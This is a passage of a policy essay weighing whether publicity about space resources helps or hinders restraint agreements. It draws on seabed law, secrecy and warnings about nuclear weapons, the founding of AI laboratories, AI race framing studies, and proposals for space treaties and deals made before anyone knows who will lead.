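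### Whether expecting riches helped

The prospect of riches helped Pardo get governments to negotiate. Without Mero's figures, few of them would have spent years on rules for mining the seabed five kilometres down. But the prospect of riches also gave them more to fight over. Developing countries wanted a share of the revenue and access to mining technology, while companies that hoped to mine objected to the fees and production limits. President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of its mining provisions.

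In 1994, with metal prices low and mining still distant, governments rewrote those provisions to suit industrial countries. The convention came into force that year, and most of those countries then joined. The nodules had not changed, so comparing the seabed negotiations before and after this shift is more informative than comparing the seabed with Antarctica. The comparison suggests that agreement becomes easier when the prize looks less valuable or further away. Other changes also contributed, such as the end of the Cold War and the decline of support for state-run industry.

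Both Antarctic agreements fit this pattern, since governments froze their claims when they expected little from mining, and banned mining after their hopes for it had faded. The Outer Space Treaty was also written when nobody expected to mine the Moon soon. The Moon Agreement is a partial exception, because most governments expected little from mining the Moon and so few cared whether the agreement succeeded.

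The precedents therefore support starting early, as Harack argued about his asteroid poster, but not telling officials that the prize is imminent.

They are also a poor guide to how fast diplomacy can go. Pardo's convention took 15 years to negotiate and another 12 to come into force. Industry that doubled every year would grow about 130-million-fold in those 27 years. The seabed weapons ban, which took less than four years, is a better model if transformative AI arrives soon, but it was a narrow agreement to give up something that neither superpower much wanted.

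### The cases compared

| Message | Was the technology ready? | Did a restraint proposal come with it? | Grabs that followed | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman, 1945: the shelf holds oil, and the United States claims it | Yes, or nearly | No | Coastal claims of up to 200 miles | 1958 convention, which endorsed claims to the shelf |
| Mero, 1965: nodules can supply metal almost endlessly | No | No | Prospecting, one private claim, national mining laws | None directly, but Pardo used his figures |
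| Pardo, 1967: a few countries will seize the seabed's riches | No | Yes | Wider coastal zones, mostly for other reasons, and the same mining laws | 1969 moratorium, 1970 declaration, 1982 convention |
| Pardo, 1967: countries will put weapons on the seabed | Partly | Yes | None known | 1971 ban on nuclear weapons there |
| L5 Society, 1979–80: sharing will stifle a rich new industry | No | No, it opposed one | None on the Moon | Moon Agreement, without the main space powers |
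| Antarctica, 1970s and 1980s: there may be oil and minerals | No | Yes | None | 1977 pause, 1991 mining ban |

In these cases, rules came about more often when the people describing the riches also proposed a way to hold back. That may be because advocates propose restraint when they think they can get it. The cases are also not independent. Pardo used Mero's figures, the Moon Agreement used Pardo's principle, and Ratiner drew on his experience of the seabed talks when he fought the Agreement.

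The table also leaves out cases in which someone noticed a prize and kept quiet. If silence ever prevented a rush, historians would have trouble finding out. So the cases cannot show whether Pardo did better by speaking publicly than he would have by working privately with a few governments.

The absence of a rush is weak evidence too, because deep-sea, lunar and Antarctic mining would all have lost money. Where the technology was ready, as it was for offshore oil and fishing, countries extended their claims quickly. Nodule mines also cannot build copies of themselves, as space industry might, so a year's head start would have mattered far less than it might in space.

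## What happened when experts warned about nuclear weapons and AI

The physicists of 1939 and the AI researchers of the 2010s thought that whoever developed the technology first might gain power over everyone else. This is closer to what advocates of space rules fear than the seabed companies' pursuit of metal was. Experts in both fields tried keeping quiet, warning a few powerful people in private, and warning the public, and these approaches had quite different effects.

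### Szilard's plan for silence

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. He didn't know which element would sustain one, but he took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard then tried to get physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found the idea of secrecy alien. Szilard complained that precautions would seem premature to most people until it was too late to take any.

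In late 1938 chemists in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep research on this quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

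By the end of March 1939 Szilard and his friends had a workable plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Fermi reluctantly agreed.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had also misled them into thinking the key result was already public.

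On 22 April the French published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. According to Weart, the paper prompted official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

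The press had been writing about chain reactions since February 1939, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as "common knowledge" that year. Scientists wrote to their governments because a neutron count suggested that the idea would work. Talk about the Sun's output resembles the newspaper stories more than the neutron count. The closest equivalent to the count would be a machine that could build a working copy of itself, or perhaps an engineering model as convincing as the one Stone was afraid to publish.

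### What secrecy achieved

After war broke out, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists took longer to stop. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and, in the spring of 1940, asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually made the same request.

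The figure was valuable because carbon turned out to absorb almost no neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. German scientists measured it wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was vetting every American paper on fission without government help.

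Other people noticed the silence. In a 1990 letter to Physics Today, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, the physicist Abraham Pais recounts how Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through recent American, British and German journals and found no mention of fission. Flerov inferred that scientists there were doing something in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. He had a personal reason to notice, because he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits by itself and had reported it in an American journal in 1940. According to a book by the American physicist Herbert York, quoted on the blog JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that a secret project was under way. Time magazine also reported the voluntary censorship, and said that the leading American physics journal had so little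 to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

The effect of Flerov's letter is uncertain. Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, thought it may have played some role. Stalin also had information about a possible bomb from spies, and in November 1942 he asked four leading scientists how seriously to take what he had. Full-scale work began only after the war in Europe ended.

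Withholding the carbon figure therefore kept a useful detail from Germany, but an attentive expert could infer from the general silence that something was going on. Stone has created a mild version of this problem by announcing that he has a model he would rather not share. One researcher's caution is a much weaker signal than a whole field disappearing from the journals.

### Letters to one government

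While his secrecy plan was failing, Szilard began to think about warning the American government. He drafted a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and President Roosevelt received in October. It said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was already interested. A second letter from Einstein, in March 1940, reported that German interest had grown since the war began. *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reproduces a copy of this second letter, in which Einstein adds that Szilard is about to send a journal a detailed method for setting up a chain reaction. This gave officials a reason to decide quickly whether they wanted the method published.

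Despite that title, the letters did not start the race by themselves. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee, which did very little. The large American programme began after a British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. That report also grew out of a private warning, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had sent to the British government in a memorandum the year before.

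Szilard, Einstein, Frisch and Peierls each warned a single government, in confidence, that an enemy might get a terrible weapon. The obvious response was to build it first, since a treaty with Hitler was hardly possible. Germany never mounted a comparable effort, but the Manhattan Project continued even after American investigators discovered this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined it out of fear of a German bomb, was one of the very few scientists who left.

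### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

Some of the same people then tried to prevent a race with the Soviet Union. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping the countries could agree on controls. Both leaders refused. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the group's chairman, James Franck, signed a secret report to the War Department. The Franck Report argued that other countries could repeat the American work within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on an uninhabited island, with foreign representatives watching. A panel of senior scientists that included Fermi saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and two months later the United States dropped two bombs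 on Japan.

The Franck Report was right about the timing, because the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It also shows the limits of a private appeal for restraint. The officials who read it were about to gain a weapon they had spent $2 billion on, while the people who would have lost from an arms race didn't know there was anything to object to.

Public advocacy became possible only after Hiroshima. Scientists organised, lectured and lobbied for international control, and in June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and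 it distrusted both inspectors and an authority that could outvote it. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent.

Baruch's plan was an unusually ambitious restraint agreement, proposed by the United States while it led in nuclear weapons. It failed largely because the United States would have kept its lead during the transition and because the Soviet Union was already trying to catch up. China could raise the same objection to an American proposal to freeze claims in space if the United States kept nearly all of the world's launch capacity in the meantime.

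Publicity later had more success on narrower questions. Alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, though by then the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

### Warnings and the founding of AI laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, may have done more than any other individual to bring it closer, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in February 2023. In a post reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Alton also reports in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped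 introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

Altman was needling a critic who regards the launch of OpenAI as a catastrophe, so the remark is poor evidence on its own. The private emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are better evidence, because the people writing them were making decisions at the time. In May 2015, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk he thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman wrote, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

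Fear of what a rival might do with the technology was still shaping their plans in 2017. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that he worried about DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, creating an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that worry but had come to fear that Musk could become a dictator himself.

*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk was a litigant describing events eleven years earlier, and he had reason to present himself as a moral voice on AI. One commenter on the email archive suspected that someone like Musk would have found another reason to step in. Another thought that OpenAI had dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously had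 no real competition.

Musk testified that he had also met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). No crash programme or regulation followed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. That same month he registered a new AI company, xAI, which SpaceX has since bought.

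The warnings probably didn't create the race. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, AI was improving quickly for other reasons, and large profits would eventually have attracted competitors. But the emails are good evidence that the warnings helped decide who entered and how early. They also show how concern led to competition. Altman accepted that the technology was dangerous, concluded that nobody could stop it, and didn't trust Google, a rival. He could also afford to start. Szilard had reasoned in much the same way about Germany in 1939.

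### Talk of a race with China

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Harack cited in defence of his asteroid poster, distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018): describing AI as a race, actually racing, and somebody winning. They argued that the description could encourage people to cut corners on safety, make cooperation harder and start a real race, even if nobody was racing yet. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone. They relied on argument and historical analogy, since nobody had measured these effects.

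In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that quickly became popular in Silicon Valley. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He warned that China could steal the labs' work, and he expected the American government to take charge of a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

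The evidence that the essays led to the recommendation is circumstantial. The commission made its recommendation five months after the essays appeared, the two proposals were similar, and people close to the incoming administration had praised the essays. But commissioners who had spent years warning about Chinese technology didn't need Aschenbrenner to persuade them to compete, and Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison nine years earlier. The essays are also a poor example of a warning that backfired, because Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win. A day after the commission reported, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

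Commercial interests helped spread the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some of its promoters sincerely believed in it, while others wanted government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication it was well known in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its backers link it to China. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worries that talk of a race is increasing mistrust in both countries. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

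Advocates of space rules have little control over how others use their arguments. If they describe how valuable space could be to argue for a treaty, a launch company can repeat the description to argue for a subsidy, and the company will usually have more lobbyists.

### What surveys and experiments found

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most useful framing experiment, with 2,000 American adults in 2018. All of them first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third warned of the same risk but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the Musk article had a clear effect,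 reducing agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27%.

The experiment is modestly encouraging for advocates, since a warning about racing reduced support for it and a call to race had no clear effect. But even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the study can't show how hearing about one affects people who hadn't thought of it. Most respondents also didn't see military investment and cooperation with China as a choice between two options, since their answers on the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

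An older poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, found a larger shift in the other direction. After people considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted the fastest possible development rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. The pollsters asked the same people twice and had no comparison group, so some respondents may just have given the answer the questions seemed to favor.

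*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a randomised test in which about half the participants imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. All participants then estimated the chances of cooperation between the two countries. The 42 participants, recruited from an online group of people interested in AI risk, were far too few to support a firm conclusion.

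People may also behave differently from how they answer polls. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk to the player that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. This finding comes from exploratory analyses and needs to be replicated. If it holds, telling a government that it is losing is riskier than telling it that a race would be dangerous.

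None of these studies tested whether telling people about a huge prize makes them want to seize it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) comes closest. Among the 2,000 Americans surveyed, those more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it, after adjusting for sex, education and age. Familiarity was unrelated to how much they worried about China leading. RAND took this to mean that many people want America to lead because they see an opportunity, which is the reaction that critics of publicity about space fear. But the results may also reflect that people who like technology both learn more about AI and want their country to excel at it.

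### Restraint by the end of 2026

Alarm about AI has become common. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that 82% of 1,007 likely American voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The institute favours regulation, and people tend to agree with statements in polls, but voters also preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% when they had to choose. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority supported stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead over China. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens in seven countries generally preferred international rules to national ones.

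The same public is less keen on sharing control of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards, while about three quarters wanted to keep advanced AI from America's adversaries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

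It is also unclear how much of the concern comes from expert warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings since ChatGPT's release had increased public interest in regulation. Lost jobs, scams and data centres have given people more immediate reasons to dislike AI.

Three proposals in November 2026 tried to turn the concern into restraint:

- On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
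- On 23 November, as Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.
- On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, offered to collaborate but objected that their suggested measure of ability was easy to game.

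None of these binds anyone. A signatory of the Paris Call can ignore it without breaking any law, Guterres has no power to make countries negotiate, and competitors have yet to accept Altman and Brockman's offer. Still, Altman, who wrote in 2015 that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, now proposes agreed limits on it. He made the proposal while his company was at the front of the race, which it had helped to speed up for more than a decade.

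Warnings about AI encouraged both development and calls for restraint, at different times. The early warnings reached a few rich and ambitious people, some of whom started laboratories. Broad public concern and serious proposals for restraint came later, once the technology was in use, and have so far led to promises. Nuclear warnings followed a similar order, although World War II accounts for much of the early rush to build the bomb.

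### How far the lessons carry over to space

Fewer people could act on a warning about space. OpenAI's founders needed researchers, computers and some donations, and Roosevelt's committee began with a few thousand dollars. Nobody can start dismantling asteroids with so little. But a founder who feared that a rival would own the solar system could still start a company to build the robots, or buy a rocket company and an AI laboratory, both of which Musk already has.

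Claiming space should also seem less urgent because the prospect is more distant. Szilard feared that Germany could have a bomb within a few years, and Altman could name the company that was ahead in AI. No government is known to have a programme for self-replicating industry in space, so an advocate who wants to frighten an official about a rival has to speculate. Such warnings would be more persuasive if AI progress made that industry look close.

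Large activities in space are easier to see than a uranium plant or an AI training run. Rivals can count launches and track what reaches orbit, so a country that holds back has a better chance of detecting cheating than the Soviet Union or the United States had in 1946. But the important early work might be harder to detect, because engineers could design and test self-copying machines inside an ordinary factory on Earth.

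The nuclear case also suggests that a successful test of such a machine would alarm governments far more than any essay about the Sun. Baruch presented his plan ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the United States already had the weapon and the Soviet Union was working on it. Advocates of space rules still have a chance to negotiate before any country has such a machine or is working on one.

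## What publicity could gain for early restraint agreements

An advocate who keeps quiet gives up the chance to win rules through publicity. Researchers have proposed a wide range of rules, and some need much less publicity than others.

### What the advocates would ask for

MacAskill would rather delay large-scale mining and settlement in space than decide now who gets what. In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, he suggests three ways to start. Advocates could explain to experts in space law why an intelligence explosion might happen and why settling space could be easy afterwards. They could promote norms for today's small projects that would also work well for enormous ones. And they could hold at least some public discussion of large-scale uses, so that states and companies have a default to negotiate from.

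A rule that is harmless when applied to a bag of lunar soil could give away a planet if it also applied to Mercury. A rule that nobody may take more than, say, a tenth of any one body would cost today's companies nothing and still protect most of Mercury. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests pressing for a shared reading of the Outer Space Treaty that makes "seizers keepers" clearly illegal. He also suggests working out in advance a better way to allocate resources, in case the treaty's regime breaks down.

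Some of his restrictions would take effect only if an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. A government could sign such an agreement without giving up anything it does today.

The 1% threshold needs a careful definition. The trillion-dollar space market that Bajraktari expects by 2030 would be about 1% of the world economy, so ordinary satellite services could trigger the restrictions. A threshold of 1% of humanity's energy use would have a similar problem, since SpaceX hopes to add enough computing in orbit to reach it in about two years. Counting the material that machines mine and process beyond Earth might work better, because that amount is now close to zero.

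Negotiators would also have to finish the rules before anyone reached the threshold. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's economy stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in less than seven years. If it doubled every month, that growth would take less than seven months.

Forethought's list of projects to prepare for superintelligence adds several policies it calls tentatively promising. Neither Forethought nor MacAskill sorts the proposals by how much attention they need, so the table below does so roughly, based on who would have to agree and who would have reason to object.

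| Proposal | Attention needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in a new space law that makes travel to other stars conditional on international agreement | Almost none | Nobody can make the trip yet, so nobody loses anything |
| Keeping data centres in orbit under their home country's AI rules | A few informed officials | States already have jurisdiction over the spacecraft they register |
| Intense review of every payload going beyond Earth orbit | A few informed officials | American regulators already review payloads before launch |
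| Regulation and export controls on technology for self-replication | A few informed officials in each country that makes it | Governments already control other sensitive exports |
| Limits on space resources that start at a threshold | Senior officials in the main space powers | The limits cost little now but would bind whoever leads later |
| A moratorium on interstellar travel, perhaps until 2100 | A few officials now, wide support later | States can promise it easily but may struggle to enforce it |
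| Laws to break up natural monopolies in space | Wide public support | The dominant companies would fight them |
| Sharing the solar system's resources among everyone alive, with some kept for future generations | Wide public support in many countries | The actors best placed to claim the resources would have to give most of them up |

### Quiet and loud routes

The interstellar clause is the clearest case for working quietly. MacAskill thinks an advocate could get it into a new law or treaty "without much pushback". The clause could also allow travel beyond the solar system only if inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. An advocate would need to persuade its drafters, but could do so without telling anyone that the Sun could power trillions of economies like ours.

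There may be little need to publicize the moratorium either. Forethought's August 2026 article on interstellar probes argues that no probes should launch until people have agreed on rules and on a way to enforce them far from Earth. It predicts that people will recognise the need to wait before any probes leave. If that is right, an advocate would gain little by publicizing the moratorium now.

Export controls are harder to keep quiet, because companies have to know what they may not sell. A published list of the parts that matter most for self-copying machines would help a rival decide what to build. Such a list would be closer to the neutron measurements Szilard wanted to withhold than to the newspaper stories about atomic bombs.

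Rules adopted without publicity can also be fragile. The Moon Agreement had almost no defenders in Washington when the L5 Society attacked it, and a clause that passed unnoticed may have none when a company asks Congress to remove it. The interstellar clause is safer than most because it will be a long time before companies want to do what it restricts, but for the same reason it does nothing to prevent a grab inside the solar system.

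A loud public campaign might win rules that powerful companies oppose. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this approach by telling readers that whoever gets to space first will control vast resources. That warning could frighten people into supporting rules, but it doesn't offer them any benefit.

Advocates of equal sharing could cite the scale of space resources as a reason to share them. The Sun's output divided equally among about 8.2 billion people is roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts each, more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. Nobody could collect that share soon, and collecting all of it might never be practical, but even a tiny fraction of it would make someone extraordinarily rich.

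Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, which also warns about Dyson swarms, recommends a route between the two. It proposes spreading ideas within the space sector about the moral importance of the far future, and it encourages concerned people to join space companies, much as some people worried about AI safety join OpenAI or Anthropic. This would reach the people who set early norms, but it would also introduce the idea to engineers and executives who could act on it. The founding of OpenAI shows that people who worry about a technology may decide to build it first.

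### What attention could gain

Diplomats usually work on problems their ministers already know about. In *The Final Frontier* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes the harm of falling behind China in space in familiar terms such as prestige, security and trade. An official who thinks in these terms has little reason to spend months negotiating over Mercury. Publicity could make such negotiations respectable enough for governments to assign staff to them.

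Public drafts can also influence what those staff propose. *Carving up the future* argues that ordinary people are unlikely to write future treaties but can publish "seed documents" whose wording and ideas negotiators might later use. Critics can then object to a bad default before any government adopts it. In July 2026, for example, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objected that the plan for governing space in the *AI 2040* scenario would turn the distribution of wealth before AGI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources.

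States without space programmes might gain the most from publicity. *Influencing United Nations space governance* finds that the developed world is heavily overrepresented in space governance, and that companies can move to whichever country has the most favourable rules. Pardo's speech shows that excluded states will use their votes once they know what they could lose, although those votes couldn't make the United States join the convention.

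MacAskill notes that some of these states (Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan) would also have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because they control important parts of the semiconductor supply chain. He mentions this to explain how they could avoid domination by one country, but they could also demand a share of space, as long as they did so while the leader still needed their chips.

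Publicity could also make it harder to hide an attempt to claim space. Stone describes how a company could pass off the start of a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining. Its collectors might be only millimetres thick, which would make them almost invisible to telescopes on Earth when seen edge-on. The company could also work on the far side of the Sun, or say that the collectors merely powered its mine. Astronomers and rival governments are more likely to detect such a deception if they know why someone might attempt it. But companies could also use a published description of the signs to work out what to hide.

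Even an open claim to space resources can succeed if nobody objects. Stone points out that Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx missions brought back asteroid material, which the agencies treated as their own with little protest. Few people would object to scientists keeping a few grams of dust. A government that saw how the precedent might expand could accept their ownership of the samples and state publicly that it did not accept the same rule for whole asteroids. Such a statement would take little effort and would make it harder to argue later that every country had consented.

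### Deals made before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals have a reason to agree to share a prize while each of them might still lose it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such a deal to insurance, which a homeowner can't buy after lightning has struck the house.

In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has a 50% chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage, which would bring it 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. Both sides know this, and both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each side therefore values the gamble as highly as a guaranteed 100 units, but an agreement to split the prize would give each of them 5,000.

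The deal becomes harder to make as the odds shift toward one side. Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble as long as neither thinks its chance of winning is above about 92%. A side with a 99% chance would want at least 91% of the total. The weaker side should still accept the rest, since it would otherwise expect almost nothing, but the two would no longer be meaningfully sharing power.

Under the proposal to share resources among everyone alive, Americans would receive about 400 of the 10,000 units, since they are about 4% of the world's population. On the same assumptions, the United States should still prefer that guaranteed share to the gamble unless it thought its chance of winning was above about 65%. Certainty can be that valuable to a country that might otherwise lose everything, though few politicians would want to defend 4% to voters.

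The example works only if both governments know what they stand to lose, so an advocate has to tell them before either side is confident of winning. The example also assumes that one side is certain to win everything without a deal, but Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse give only about a 5% chance that a first mover gains a decisive advantage by shutting others out of space. If there is a 95% chance that the two sides would end up with 5,000 units each anyway, each should be willing to give up at most about 18% of its share to remove the risk. Removing this smaller risk would still justify a great deal of inspection, but it is a much weaker reason to negotiate.

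The case for a deal also depends on how leaders feel about risk. A government that valued every extra unit equally would see no benefit in the even split, because the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units on average. MacAskill is fairly optimistic and expects most leaders to want to slow down a very fast intelligence explosion, since people at the top have little to gain by gambling on a new world order. He also thinks 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. Publicity about how unsettling such rapid change would be might appeal to that caution more than publicity about the Sun's output.

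It may already be late for an even split between the US and China. The 99% US launch share projected on Forethought's podcast isn't a 99% chance of winning, because China could still pull ahead on Earth or copy American rockets. But an American official who confused the two would think an equal split was a bad deal, and an advocate who emphasizes the American lead makes such a split less attractive to the Americans.

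Commenters on finm's summary of the article *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) question what such a deal should contain. Owen Cotton-Barratt suspects wise deals would look quite different from any in the article. He suggests agreeing on general principles of exchange and leaving better-informed people to interpret them later. OscarD would prefer a single superintelligence, built jointly by the United States and China, to a universe divided into two camps. He or she expects there isn't much to do about the idea until the relevant parties take such things more seriously. That could be an argument for publicity or for waiting.

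### Whether the agreements would hold

The Outer Space Treaty is a poor model for enforcement. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the treaty's enforcement mechanisms are weak and that it relies on its parties' goodwill. A country that expected to control most of the solar system by cheating would need a stronger reason than goodwill to comply.

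The Forethought article on early deals suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations before those violations became decisive. Each side would have to see what the other was building, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with satellites and inspections under their nuclear treaties. Fast replication would make this difficult, because a plant that doubled every month could grow eightfold between quarterly inspections.

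The article also considers AI systems that would punish their own side for breaking the deal, and a jointly built military force run by AI. It expresses slight optimism that some combination could work, but says that such mechanisms may seem too strange to the people in charge. These mechanisms would also need trustworthy AI. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI agents willing to break the law would undermine agreements made before AGI, including any about settling space.

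Advocates also disagree about how long an agreement should last. MacAskill wants new institutions to expire unless governments renew them, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. He cites Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later.

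However, temporary deals are much less valuable as insurance. The article on early deals warns that whichever side is stronger at renewal can demand better terms, and that both sides might race to improve their positions beforehand. Intelsat's members could reasonably wait nine years for permanent terms, but an industry that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold in that time. An agreement on space could reduce this problem by keeping its limits in force until the parties replaced them. A party that wanted to mine more would then have to negotiate instead of waiting for the limits to expire.

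### Ridicule, industry and timing

Many people will find the subject absurd. One reader of Forethought's list of projects called it "second coming/prepper level stuff". An official who reacts the same way may also dismiss more modest proposals, such as payload review, because of who is making them.

An idea that is ridiculed at first can later be taken seriously. When the economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1959 that the American government sell radio frequencies, an official asked whether it was all a joke. The first American auction, in 1994, raised more than $600 million, and later ones have raised tens of billions. Coase was right, but the first auction came 35 years after his proposal, and spectrum had buyers who could use it immediately.

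Opposition from industry may do more harm than ridicule. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a "New Space lobby" that wants governments to read the ban on appropriation more narrowly. Forethought has heard that the whole space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, and concludes that even small investments in independent advocacy could have a large effect. That may be true while companies ignore the advocates. But SpaceX invested nearly $9 billion in AI and space in one quarter of 2026, and if it felt threatened, it could match the industry's entire annual lobbying budget with about 1% of that amount.

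Forethought also has a doubt about timing. If space becomes important only late in an intelligence explosion, people could have forgotten today's campaign by then, or its proposals could be obsolete. This is a stronger objection to a campaign that takes a lot of money and work than to a clause that takes little of either. It doesn't settle when to begin negotiations, because the Law of the Sea took decades to negotiate and an intelligence explosion might last only a few years.

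### Who benefits from silence

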